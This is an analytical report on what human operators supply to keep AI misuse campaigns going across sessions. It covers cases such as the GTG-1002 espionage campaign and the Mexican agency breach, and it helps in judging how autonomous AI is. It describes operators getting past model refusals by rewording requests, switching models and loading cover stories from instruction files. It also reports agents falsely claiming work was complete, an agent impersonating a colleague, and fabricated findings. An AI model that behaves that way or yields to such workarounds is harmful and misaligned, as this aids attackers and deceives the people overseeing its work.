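# What human operators supply to keep AI misuse campaigns going across sessions

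## Sessions, memory and what makes an operation persist

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files and use the web in a loop, rather than only answer questions. Since 2025, AI companies have reported hackers, propagandists and fraudsters using agents in operations that lasted weeks or months. The agents worked in many separate sessions, each of which began with an empty memory. To continue the operation from one session to the next, someone or something had to restart what had crashed, reload the notes, keep the accounts open and pick the next target. Operational persistence means keeping an operation going toward its aim through such failures, resets and interruptions. What we can learn from these cases about AI acting alone depends on how much of that persistence came from the AI and how much from the people in charge.

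### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. These normally stop changing once the developer releases the model. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Nothing a user types alters the weights, every interaction starts fresh, and the model changes only when the developer trains and releases a new version. A chatbot that seems to remember a user's name is reading a stored note. *Teaching AI to learn*, published by Transformer, compares such a model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his skin.

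There are partial exceptions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor retrains its model on users' reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. But this retraining pools billions of tokens from many users and doesn't give one user's agent its own notes from the day before. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on practice maths problems, and let it write in new values. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. But the edit targeted a general fault, answers that ran on until they hit a length limit, and stored no record of any piece of work. Each session also started from the original weights, and software outside the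 model tested the edit before the model could submit it.

Within a session, a model works from its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The window holds the instructions, the conversation so far and whatever the tools have returned. Its size is measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Transformer reports that several companies offer windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. An agent that runs commands all day can still fill a window that size, and its work gets worse before then. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* that every model recalls less accurately as its window fills. This is partly because the model relates each token to every other, so *n* tokens produce *n*² pairs, and doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

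When a session ends, the model loses the contents of its context window. Pasting the whole record into the next session works for a while, but the record eventually outgrows the window, as *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) points out. Information therefore carries over only if a person or a piece of software stores it and loads it again.

The simplest way to carry work from one session to the next is for a person to paste in yesterday's summary. A memory file, which is a stored document of findings or standing instructions that later sessions load, does this with less typing. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model outputs a request to create, read or change such a file, and the customer's software carries it out on the customer's storage. The tool comes with an instruction for the model to check the memory directory before doing anything else, because the context window "might be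 reset at any moment".

The software that carries out these requests is part of the scaffold (also called a harness), the program around a model that gives it tools, stores its state and decides when to call it again. A scaffold can have the model summarise a nearly full context window, then start a new one with only the summary, which is called compaction. It can also recover from crashes. In the hosted service that Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, a log of every event is stored outside the program that calls the model. If that program crashes, a new copy fetches the log and resumes from the last entry.

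*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 600 work assignments arranged in ladders of five, puts this division into notation. Let θ stand for the weights, *s* for everything the scaffold retains, *e* for the latest experience and *U* for the rule that updates the agent. Learning in general is then

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

and with frozen weights the result is just $(\theta_n, s_{n+1})$. Anything the agent gains from experience has to pass through *s*. Current agents make middling use of it. The benchmark's team tested 17 combinations of model and scaffold with frozen weights, letting each carry its retained state from task to task. The best of them, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

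That score mixes memory with the difficulty of the assignments. Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, come closer to isolating memory. They ran the same frozen models over repeated trials, with and without a store of lessons from earlier trials. Both groups performed equally at first, but only the agents with the store improved, and they did so as it filled. Tablan and Taylor work for The Memory Company, so they had a stake in the result, but it is the result we would expect from the notation.

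### Twenty sessions of harmless work

Suppose a developer has an agent build a booking system for a village hall. The job takes three weeks and twenty sessions. Session 7 was meant to add payments, and session 8 should add cancellations. Between the two, all of this has to happen:

- Something notices that session 7 has stopped, and can tell a finished job from a crash, a stall or a full context window.
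- Something saves the code, together with a record of what session 7 did, what failed and what remains. It has to do so before the context disappears.
- Somebody or something checks that record. If it lists payments as working and they don't work, session 8 will build on a fault.
- The computer stays on, or a replacement gets the same software and the same test data.
- The logins for the code store, the hosting account and the payment service still work, or someone renews them.
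- The account with the AI company stays open and somebody pays the bill.
- Something launches session 8 and loads the record and the standing instructions.
- Somebody decides that cancellations are still the right next step. The hall committee may have gone off the idea of online payment, or the money may have run out.

Twenty sessions have nineteen such gaps. If each gap went right 95% of the time, and one bad gap ended the project, the chance of finishing would be 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. At 99% per gap, it would be about 83%. Real projects survive far more often than that because someone repairs the bad gaps. People can easily leave out this repair work when they describe who built the booking system.

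The items on the list serve four functions. *Noticing failure and restarting* covers watching and launching. *Carrying context* covers saving, checking and reloading the record. *Maintaining computing and access* covers the machine, the logins and the bill. *Deciding whether to continue or change course*, the last item on the list, is probably the hardest to leave to a simple script because it requires some understanding of the project's purpose.

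Software can take over a good deal of this. For projects that span many sessions, Anthropic recommends that the first session set up a progress log, a feature checklist and a start-up script. Each later session should start by reading them, tick off a feature only after testing it from end to end, and finish by updating the log. This takes care of most of the work of carrying context, but not the bill or the committee. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) announces a scheduled process, called dreaming, that reviews past sessions and tidies the memory between them, with or without a human reviewing the changes. A separate grader can also check an agent's output against the user's written standard and have the agent try again.

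Even in that setup, a person wrote the standard, switched on the schedule and holds the account. It helps to distinguish a person who steps in between sessions from one who built or rented software in advance to do so. The second contribution is much easier to overlook because nobody appears to be doing anything at the time. Agents can also write this software, and then it matters who wanted it and who kept it running.

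### The security sense of "persistence"

Security specialists already use "persistence" in a narrower sense. The *Persistence* entry in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods defines it as the techniques intruders use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". A hidden account on a victim's server is one example.

A foothold like that can survive for a year after the group that planted it has disbanded, so lasting access doesn't mean the operation has lasted. Some groups also lose every foothold, break in somewhere else and carry on. Keeping a foothold, which is on the victim's machines, is one part of maintaining computing and access. The operator, meaning the person or group directing the AI, holds most of what keeps an operation going.

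### Why it matters who joined the sessions

A break-in could result from misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, or from misalignment, where a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Whether a misuse case shows what a misaligned system could do depends on who supplied the four functions. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), for instance, credits the AI with 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic drew conclusions about misuse from that figure, and applying it to systems that act against everyone's wishes requires a further inference.

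The operator of a misuse campaign wants it to continue, and will restart, reload, pay and decide as often as necessary. A misaligned system has no such helper, or at least none who knows what they are helping with. If a person restarts every dead session, the campaign lasts for weeks whether or not the agent could have recovered by itself, so its length is not evidence of the agent's ability to recover. The evidence about what a misaligned system could do is similarly weaker for each function that people supplied, but it is unaffected for the work that agents did within their sessions.

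The percentage of work an agent does can hide how much a project depends on a person. If each session on the village hall project lasts four hours and the developer spends ten minutes on each gap between sessions, then over 20 sessions the agent works for 80 hours and the developer for a little over three. The agent does 96% of the work, but the project would end after the first session without the developer.

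None of this shows that a model couldn't have done what a person did for it. Restarting by hand may simply have been easy. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar case at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context limit approached, so engineers built context resets into the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, and the resets had become "dead weight". Someone who looked only at the scaffold would have underrated the newer model. So where people connected the sessions, the campaign doesn't show whether the agent could have done so itself. That evidence has to come from elsewhere, for example from measured time horizons (the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability) or from incidents in which agents had no operator behind them.

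### What company threat reports can show

Much of the public record on these campaigns consists of threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they caught and banned. Each company sees only its own service. Anthropic wrote of the 2025 espionage case that "we only have visibility into Claude usage". If an operator divides the work between two companies' models, each company sees only part of the operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated groups may choose open-source models or another provider to avoid monitoring. If so, the public record could be missing the operations with the most self-sufficient scaffolds.

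Companies then choose which cases to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic warns that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. At the moment, a case is novel largely because of the AI's autonomy, so the selection probably favors campaigns in which the AI did a lot. Even in these campaigns, Anthropic reports that humans set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

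In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, again a subset, chosen because the company had enough detail about them. They sorted 13,873 observed actions into MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques. They think the most dangerous actors increasingly stand out by the scaffolds they build to chain those techniques together, and the catalogue has no entry for that. The counts therefore show what attackers asked the models to do, but very little about how they kept their operations going.

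The company also observes an operation through the requests it receives. A request that reopens yesterday's work looks much the same whether a person typed it or a timer sent it, and renewing a rented server or dropping a target may leave no trace. Anthropic based its 80 to 90 percent figure on tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity. Several operations a second is good evidence that nobody was typing them, but it doesn't show who restarted the system after it stopped. The reports should be most informative about how context is carried between sessions, because a model can use notes only once they enter its context window, where the company can read them.

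## Restarting runs that stall or fail

A run is one continuous execution of an agent, from launch until it finishes, fails or is stopped. Many runs end before the work is done, so an operation that lasts for weeks has to resume after each one. A person or a script can easily relaunch the agent, but noticing that a run has failed and working out why are harder.

### How runs end early

Some runs end with an explicit signal, such as a refusal from the model, an error code from a crashed program, or an exhausted budget of time, tokens or money. A short script can detect these signals and restart the run. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, describes one attack agent that worked for hours until it reached its objective, hit a time limit or was told to stop.

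A loop is harder to catch than a crash because the agent keeps running. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) retells a run from a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was located. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", asked someone else, and then reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A script watching for crashes would not have intervened, because nothing crashed.

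A false report of success gives no sign that the run has failed. If the scaffold accepts the report without checking it, it marks the job as done and starts the next one, which builds on the unfinished work. The scaffold can also produce the false report itself. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system and found that in 26 of them the AI provider's content filter had cut off the lead agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. People had previously labelled which agent was to blame for each failure, and in 21 of the 25 they blamed an agent that the filter hadn't cut off.

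The operator's next step depends on why the run stopped. After a timeout, relaunching may be enough. A model that refused a request will often refuse the same wording again, so the operator rephrases it or tries another model. If a tool is broken, the operator switches tools. An agent stuck in a loop usually has a false statement in its context, and relaunching it with the same notes reintroduces the error.

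### The breach of Mexican government agencies

From December 2025 to February 2026, somebody used AI models to break into Mexican government agencies and steal records, including those of 195 million taxpayers. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, reconstructed the campaign from material the attacker had left exposed online, which included long conversations with Claude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026), a Bloomberg story, Gambit released its first findings while announcing that it had raised $61 million, so it had a commercial interest in a striking case. But Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking*, which draws on conversations the company found on one of the attacker's servers, closely matches Gambit's account.

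Sources disagree about who attacked the Mexican agencies and how many victims there were. Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* attributes the attack to a lone hacker, Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions* attributes it to a small group, and Trend Micro says only that it was a Spanish-speaking individual or group. In March, Paganini (2026) reported ten agencies and a financial institution as victims in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, while coverage of Gambit's fuller April technical report gives nine agencies. The later count is probably more accurate.

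Some of the agencies deny being breached. The tax authority found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. Monterrey's water utility said it had detected no intrusions in the second half of 2025, but *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, dates the break-in there to January 2026, so the two accounts don't conflict.

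The campaign nearly stalled at the start. Claude warned the user about malicious intent and objected to instructions to hide traces of the work. The operator changed approach, and Claude began to comply after about 40 minutes, according to Live Science. Claude still refused some requests throughout the campaign, and the operator kept rewording them, which a simple restart script would not have done.

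Gambit told Bloomberg that the operator also turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems or lacked information. OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attempts that broke its rules. But Gambit counted 2,597 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had written about data from 305 servers, so the tools can't have refused all of the operator's requests.

Dragos found that Claude wrote the campaign's main tool, a script of about 17,000 lines, and kept revising it as parts failed. The operator interrupted and corrected the agent whenever it went off course, according to Trend Micro. Some attempts still failed. At the water utility, Claude identified a server that might lead to the industrial control systems and tried many passwords to log in. None worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the attacker got any further there.

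### What the prompt counts show

Gambit's technical report, as quoted by Hackread, lists 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands executed by AI and 34 sessions on victims' live systems. On average, the attacker entered one prompt for every 4.9 commands, with 32 prompts and 156 commands per session.

This is fairly good evidence that the agent didn't usually work alone for long stretches. The campaign against online retailers looks quite different. Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, counted 1,951 human prompts over 260 sessions of the agent running it, or 7.5 per session, and two other AI tools did much of the searching and breaking in with hardly any human attention. Even there, the operator switched to an older Claude model because newer ones had refused.

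The ratios have several weaknesses as a measure of human involvement:

- An average hides the spread. A few runs of several hundred commands, mixed with many single commands, could also average 4.9.
- Prompts differ in what they contribute. "Continue" counts the same as an instruction that rescues a failing attack.
- Commands differ too. One may list the contents of a folder, and another may start a script that copies data all night.
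- Work away from the keyboard leaves no prompt. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that, according to Gambit, the attackers breached several of the victims by manual methods. Somebody presumably also read at least some of those 2,597 reports.

We also can't tell from the ratios whether the prompts were necessary. It would help to know how many of the 1,088 prompts followed a failure, and how many of those failures the agent would have fixed on its own.

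### The arithmetic of restarts

Suppose a job has 50 steps, each step has a 95% chance of success, and one uncorrected failure ruins the job. An unattended agent that never retries has a 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, chance of finishing. The 95% figure is illustrative. Real success rates depend on the model and fall as tasks get longer.

Now allow one retry per step. Let *d* be the probability that someone or something notices a failure, and *r* the probability that the retry works. The chance of finishing is

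$$P = \bigl(p + (1-p)\,d\,r\bigr)^{50}.$$

If a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt, *r* is also 0.95. When every failure is noticed, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole job succeeds 88% of the time. When only half the failures are noticed, the job's success rate falls to 26%.

| After a failed step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| No retry | 7.7% |
| One retry, every failure noticed | 88% |
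| One retry, half of failures noticed | 26% |
| Unlimited retries, half of failures noticed | 27% |
| One retry, every failure noticed, half of them certain to recur | 26% |
| One retry, half of failures noticed, half of them certain to recur | 14% |

Because the formula multiplies *d* by *r*, halving the chance of noticing a failure has the same effect as halving the chance that the retry works. Extra retries don't make up for missed failures, because nobody retries a step they believe has worked. Even unlimited retries only raise 26% to 27%.

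All of this assumes that attempts are independent, so that a step that has just failed is as likely to succeed on the next try as it was on the first. Retries often break that assumption. If a step failed because the password was wrong, the plan was mistaken or the model refused the request, a second identical attempt will probably fail for the same reason. Suppose half of all failures have a lasting cause. Then *r* drops from 0.95 to 0.475, and the chance of finishing falls from 88% to 26% even though every failure gets noticed.

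Many failures seem to have causes that a restart would not fix. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether 95 failed runs could have been rescued by returning the agent to its state just before the error. The model judged that this would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, it attributed the failure to the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated the error. These proportions probably overstate the problem, because runs in which a retry worked are less likely to end up in a collection of failures. The team also reported no human check of the model's judgments.

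A person who diagnoses the failure can raise *r* by making the second attempt different from the first, as the operator in Mexico did by changing the wording, the tool or the model. Software can do this too, if it can tell what needs changing.

Steps in the same job can also tend to succeed or fail together, in which case assuming independence makes the unattended agent look worse than it is. If half of all jobs are easy, with 99% success per step, and half are hard, with 91%, the average is still 95%. But about 31% of jobs finish without any retries, more than if steps were independent, because the failures are concentrated in the hard jobs. If every failure is noticed and each failed step is retried once, this rises to 83%, a smaller gain than with independent steps.

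### How well agents notice and repair their own errors

Agents can do some of the noticing and retrying themselves. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,403 errors from recorded runs of agents doing desktop and web tasks, and checked whether the agent recovered from each error without help. Agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, taking a median of two steps on the desktop and three on the web. When an agent visibly recognised its error, it typically did so after about one step. Some recoveries took much longer, up to 78 steps.

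Recovering from only some errors helped very little. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those on which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those on which they recovered from none. Agents presumably recover from errors and complete tasks more often when the tasks are easier, so recovery may not explain the whole gap. But the pattern fits the assumption that a single uncorrected failure can ruin a job.

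A recovery rate like this corresponds to the product *d* × *r* in the formula. The imaginary 50-step job succeeds 32% of the time with the desktop rate of 54.8% and 18% of the time with the web rate. Both are well above 7.7% and well below 88%. Newer models will probably do better, since all the models in the study are at least several generations behind today's best. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 45.6% of its errors and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 65.9%. The later model's rate would give a 42% chance of success on the 50-step job.

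A person can prevent most of the remaining failures with little effort. If someone supervising the agent with the 54.8% recovery rate notices 90% of the errors it leaves behind, and their fixes work 95% of the time, success rises from 32% to 85% with about one intervention per 50 steps. The operator in Mexico typed about ten prompts per 50 commands. A command isn't the same as a step in this calculation, but the operator clearly had plenty of opportunities to catch what the agent missed.

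Agents seem not to recognise most of the errors they leave uncorrected, even when the evidence is available to them. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the fault. The typical response was a new plan based on the same mistaken belief. Since the sample contains only failures, we can't conclude that agents never act on such evidence. *ReflectPO* (2026) cites a separate benchmark, ReflecTool-Bench, on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising errors that came from outside.

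Agents, including recent and capable ones, also report unfinished work as finished. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted in their context windows and to explain what they had covered. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 opened every file in 39 runs out of 100, admitted the gap in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. Agents that falsely claimed complete reviews missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An operator who restarted only the runs that reported failure would have missed most of the incomplete reviews.

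Having a second model check the first works less well than you might hope. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five AI judges on customer-service conversations in which the agent either had completed the task or only said so. No judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, while a simple program trained on word frequencies scored 0.83. The judges tended to take confident closing language as proof of success. They were fairly old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones may be harder to fool.

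Software can also help once a person or program has spotted the error. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint and take a different path. The system raised success rates on long tasks with several models and scaffolds. Taking a different path helps with the common-cause problem if the agent goes back far enough to undo the bad decision.

Checking an agent's result against the outside world looks more promising than getting a second opinion. In the airline and retail tasks that Advani studied, agents reported success in 45 to 48% of the cases where they had failed. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result independently, agents reported success in only 3% of failed cases. The telecom tasks may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

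Hackers often get this kind of check without extra work, since a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. This may be why false reports seem to have done less harm to the retailer campaign than the file-review results would suggest. Sela could check a substantial part of what the agents in that campaign claimed, and found that part accurate. But somebody or something still has to make the check. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes reported findings it had made up, and the operators had to validate its results themselves.

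## Carrying context from one session to the next

An operator who relaunches a failed run also has to give the new session a record of the work so far. In several reported campaigns, the AI wrote much of that record, while people built or chose the software that stored and reloaded it. It is therefore harder than with restarts to say who kept the operation going.

### How a record gets from one session to the next

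In the village hall project, the record goes through five steps between session 7, which adds payments, and session 8:

1. *Recording.* Someone or something picks out what later sessions will need from hours of commands and output, for example that card payments work and refunds don't.
2. *Storing.* The record goes somewhere that outlasts the session, such as a file or a database.
3. *Updating.* New findings replace old ones. If session 6 noted that payments didn't exist yet, that note should go.
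4. *Selecting.* Once the record is too long to load in full, something chooses which parts session 8 sees.
5. *Checking.* Somebody or something tests whether the record is true, ideally before session 8 relies on it.

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, give a precise definition of where such a chain breaks. They follow a fact from the event *x* in which it appears, through successive versions of a stored record *m*, into the context *C* that the model sees, and on to its answer *a*:

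$$x \xrightarrow{\text{write}} m_0 \xrightarrow{\text{update}} m_J \xrightarrow{\text{retrieve}} C \xrightarrow{\text{answer}} a$$

A stage is faulty if a needed fact is correct in its input but wrong or missing in its output. The source of an error is the earliest faulty stage. If a test in session 7 showed that refunds were broken, but the log reads "payments done", the source is the writing stage, even though the problem only appears after session 8 has built on the log.

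This definition doesn't cover an agent that reports that the test passed without having run it. In that case, every stage of the memory works correctly but preserves a false report.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

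The operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and the framework had Claude scout it. Claude split the attack into small technical jobs and passed them to other instances of Claude, often working on several targets at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude they worked for security firms carrying out defensive tests. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones.

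People decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. Alongside its estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, Anthropic puts people's share at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It also published two examples with times attached. The last column here is calculated from the extremes of its ranges:

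| Example | Claude's work | Operator's work | Operator's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 1–14% |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 1–14% |

In the first example, Claude found a weakness and prepared an attack. After the operator reviewed its findings and approved, Claude broke in and explored the internal network. In the second, Claude copied a database, sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. The operator approved the final selection of data to take.

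The midpoints of the ranges put the operator's share at about 4 or 5 percent, well below the 10 to 20 percent estimated for the whole campaign. The examples leave out choosing targets, persuading Claude to cooperate and building the framework, and the campaign estimate may include some of that work. It may also measure effort by something other than time.

The review times also look short given how much checking Claude's made-up findings required. Claude reported logins that didn't work and presented public information as critical discoveries. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In twenty minutes, an operator could read a summary of six hours' work but probably couldn't test much of it. The operators either checked the findings at other times or found out which claims were false when the next step failed.

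### Who kept the context in GTG-1002

Anthropic gives two accounts of how the campaign kept track of its progress. When describing the architecture, it says the operators' "orchestration logic maintained attack state" and combined results from many sessions. On the next page, it says Claude "maintained persistent operational context across sessions spanning multiple days", so nobody had to reconstruct progress by hand.

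The model retains nothing between sessions, so the second account can't be literally true of it. "Claude" here must mean the model together with the files and software around it. The two accounts are consistent if we distinguish building the memory system from writing its contents.

The operators developed the framework that stored each attack's state and moved the attack from one phase to the next. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* places this state on servers the group ran, although the entry appears to draw on Anthropic's account and so isn't independent evidence. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude helped write the framework's code.

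Throughout the campaign, Claude wrote structured text files listing the services it had discovered, the logins and data it had stolen, the methods it had used and how far each attack had got. These files let the operators resume after interruptions.

The group's files and servers preserved the context between sessions. If the group had switched to another company's model halfway through, the new model could have read the files and carried on. Claude, however, would have had to start again from nothing if the group had lost its files and servers. Very little would have been stored without Claude's notes, unless people had done the writing themselves, which would have been far slower.

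It is less clear who selected what context each session received. The framework adapted its requests to whatever Claude had discovered, which suggests that software made the selection. But Claude also coordinated the work and divided up the jobs, so it probably made some of the selection itself. The operators also wanted to hide the wider attack from the instances doing the individual jobs. A full record would have revealed it, so the system had to keep some context out of those sessions.

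The strongest evidence of what an AI could do without an operator is that Claude wrote the notes in a campaign against real targets. The campaign is weaker evidence that an AI could build the software to store and reload them, but that may not be much of an obstacle. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that attackers of every kind had adopted GTG-1002's way of working, and that free attack frameworks such as PentAGI provide much of the same scaffolding. Another Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, kept similar campaign records. Claude had also written the 17,000-line tool used in the Mexican breaches, so it could presumably write software to store and reload notes. The campaign provides the least evidence about whether Claude could have kept its own notes accurate, since people did the validating.

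People also carried some of the context themselves. Anthropic found that Claude's files made it easy for one operator to take over from another. It also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use once the first operation had collected the intelligence it wanted. These were handoffs, in which an unfinished job and its records pass from one run, agent or person to another. A new team can ask the previous one about a strange entry in the files, whereas a new session of Claude has only the files.

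### Standing instructions and doctrine files

Some campaigns used much simpler memory. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who, in about a month, used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000.

This operator kept standing instructions in a file called CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads automatically and which "provided persistent context for every interaction". The file contained a cover story about authorised security testing, a set of preferred methods and a scheme for ranking targets. The operator in the Mexican case spent about 40 minutes getting Claude to comply. With the cover story in a file, the extortionist presumably didn't have to persuade Claude again in each session.

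Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide", because Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to steal and how to word the demands. The file alone also wouldn't have shown where the last session had stopped. But a simulated version published by Anthropic includes requests to retain context and keep logs, and a simulated session summary lists abandoned targets and the current main target. So the campaign probably had two kinds of memory: the operator's fixed instructions and Claude's own notes on progress.

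Propaganda campaigns can run on the fixed instructions alone, because each fake news article rarely depends on the one before it. Hackers also need a record of what earlier sessions produced, such as stolen logins. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes influence operations that reused files of political doctrine almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. One operator, whom Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, ran an AI persona called Deadshot on a private platform. A master file gave the persona the same mission each time, to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, and named the senior officials who were to receive the work.

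A second operation, linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group People's Mojahedin, used a shared agent with separate memory files for each workspace. Its members added lists of banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. One of them loaded the group's founding doctrine for the others to reuse. These files let the agent keep producing material without anyone directing each session. Shared files can also replace coordination among people. Anthropic notes that the people producing content in such operations didn't need to know one another.

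Prompt counts also don't measure this kind of work. An operator may spend an afternoon writing a doctrine file, which then shapes every session that loads it.

| | Who wrote the memory | What later sessions received | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Findings and progress, chosen by the framework and perhaps by Claude | The operators |
| Extortion campaign | The operator, and probably Claude | The whole instruction file, plus summaries of progress | Not reported |
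| Emirati-linked operation | The operator | The same doctrine each time | Not reported |
| Mojahedin-linked operation | Its members | The files for that workspace | Correctors, managers and a committee reviewed the output |

In these cases, people wrote down the aims, which change slowly enough that a person can write them once. The AI recorded the findings, which pile up far faster than a person could write them down.

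The two kinds of memory also need different checks, because a hacker's notes must be accurate to be useful, while propaganda only has to match the operation's political message. In an operation tied to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the warnings and present everything as confirmed. People in the Mojahedin-linked operation reviewed its output, but a reviewer who checks for tone and loyalty may not notice or care about factual errors.

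### Memory in legitimate long-running projects

Developers who want an agent to work for days on a legitimate project have the same problem, and they have published much more about it. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes two ways Claude Opus 4.5 failed when engineers ran it in a loop with only a short request to build a web application. In early sessions, the model tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving a half-finished feature and no notes, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. In later sessions, it saw that much of the application already worked and declared the project finished.

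The progress log that Anthropic recommends makes up for the missing notes, and the feature checklist guards against finishing too early. In one test the checklist had more than 200 entries, all marked as failing at the start. A model starting a new session could then check how much was left instead of judging it from the state of the code.

Someone still has to check that the items marked done on the checklist are actually done. In Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), an engineer gave this job to a separate agent. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. The agents communicated by writing files. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done, and for one stage they listed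 27 criteria.

The engineer asked this system and a single agent to build the same tool for making video games. The single agent's version looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a game the engineer could play, but it cost more than 20 times as much.

The evaluator wasn't very useful at first. It found real faults, then generated reasons to approve the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. No person checked the work while the system was running, but the system could check itself only because a person had spent time refining those instructions beforehand.

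The need for this kind of help is shrinking. With Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the separate stages and had the evaluator test the program once, at the end. The evaluator still caught problems in the parts of the job that were hardest for the model.

Attackers have built similar checks. A Russian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 used a workflow that retested each reported way into a system and added it to the running report only if it still worked. This protects the record better than GTG-1002's arrangement seems to have done, because it keeps false findings out of the file that later sessions read.

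### How errors get into memory and multiply

Most research on faulty memory uses chatbots, puzzles or simulated household tasks, and often small models. The mechanisms it describes probably apply to longer operations better than the percentages it reports.

Errors can enter at any step. Jiang and colleagues studied 467 wrong answers from a small model that had to remember conversations containing text and pictures. They traced 394 of the errors to a source by replacing each stage's output with a correct version and checking whether this fixed the answer. Retrieval accounted for 34% of those, more than writing (18%) and updating (10%) combined. In the rest, the model had the right information but still answered wrongly. *HaluMem* (2025), a test of agents' memory systems, lists several kinds of updating failure: wrong changes to old entries, missing new information and versions that contradict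 each other.

A false record in the store looks like any other. Jiang and colleagues planted errors in the memory and found that the model retrieved them and quoted them as evidence. The errors did the most damage when no other record contained the same fact. An attack log kept by one agent may well have only one entry on a given server, so nothing would contradict a mistake in it.

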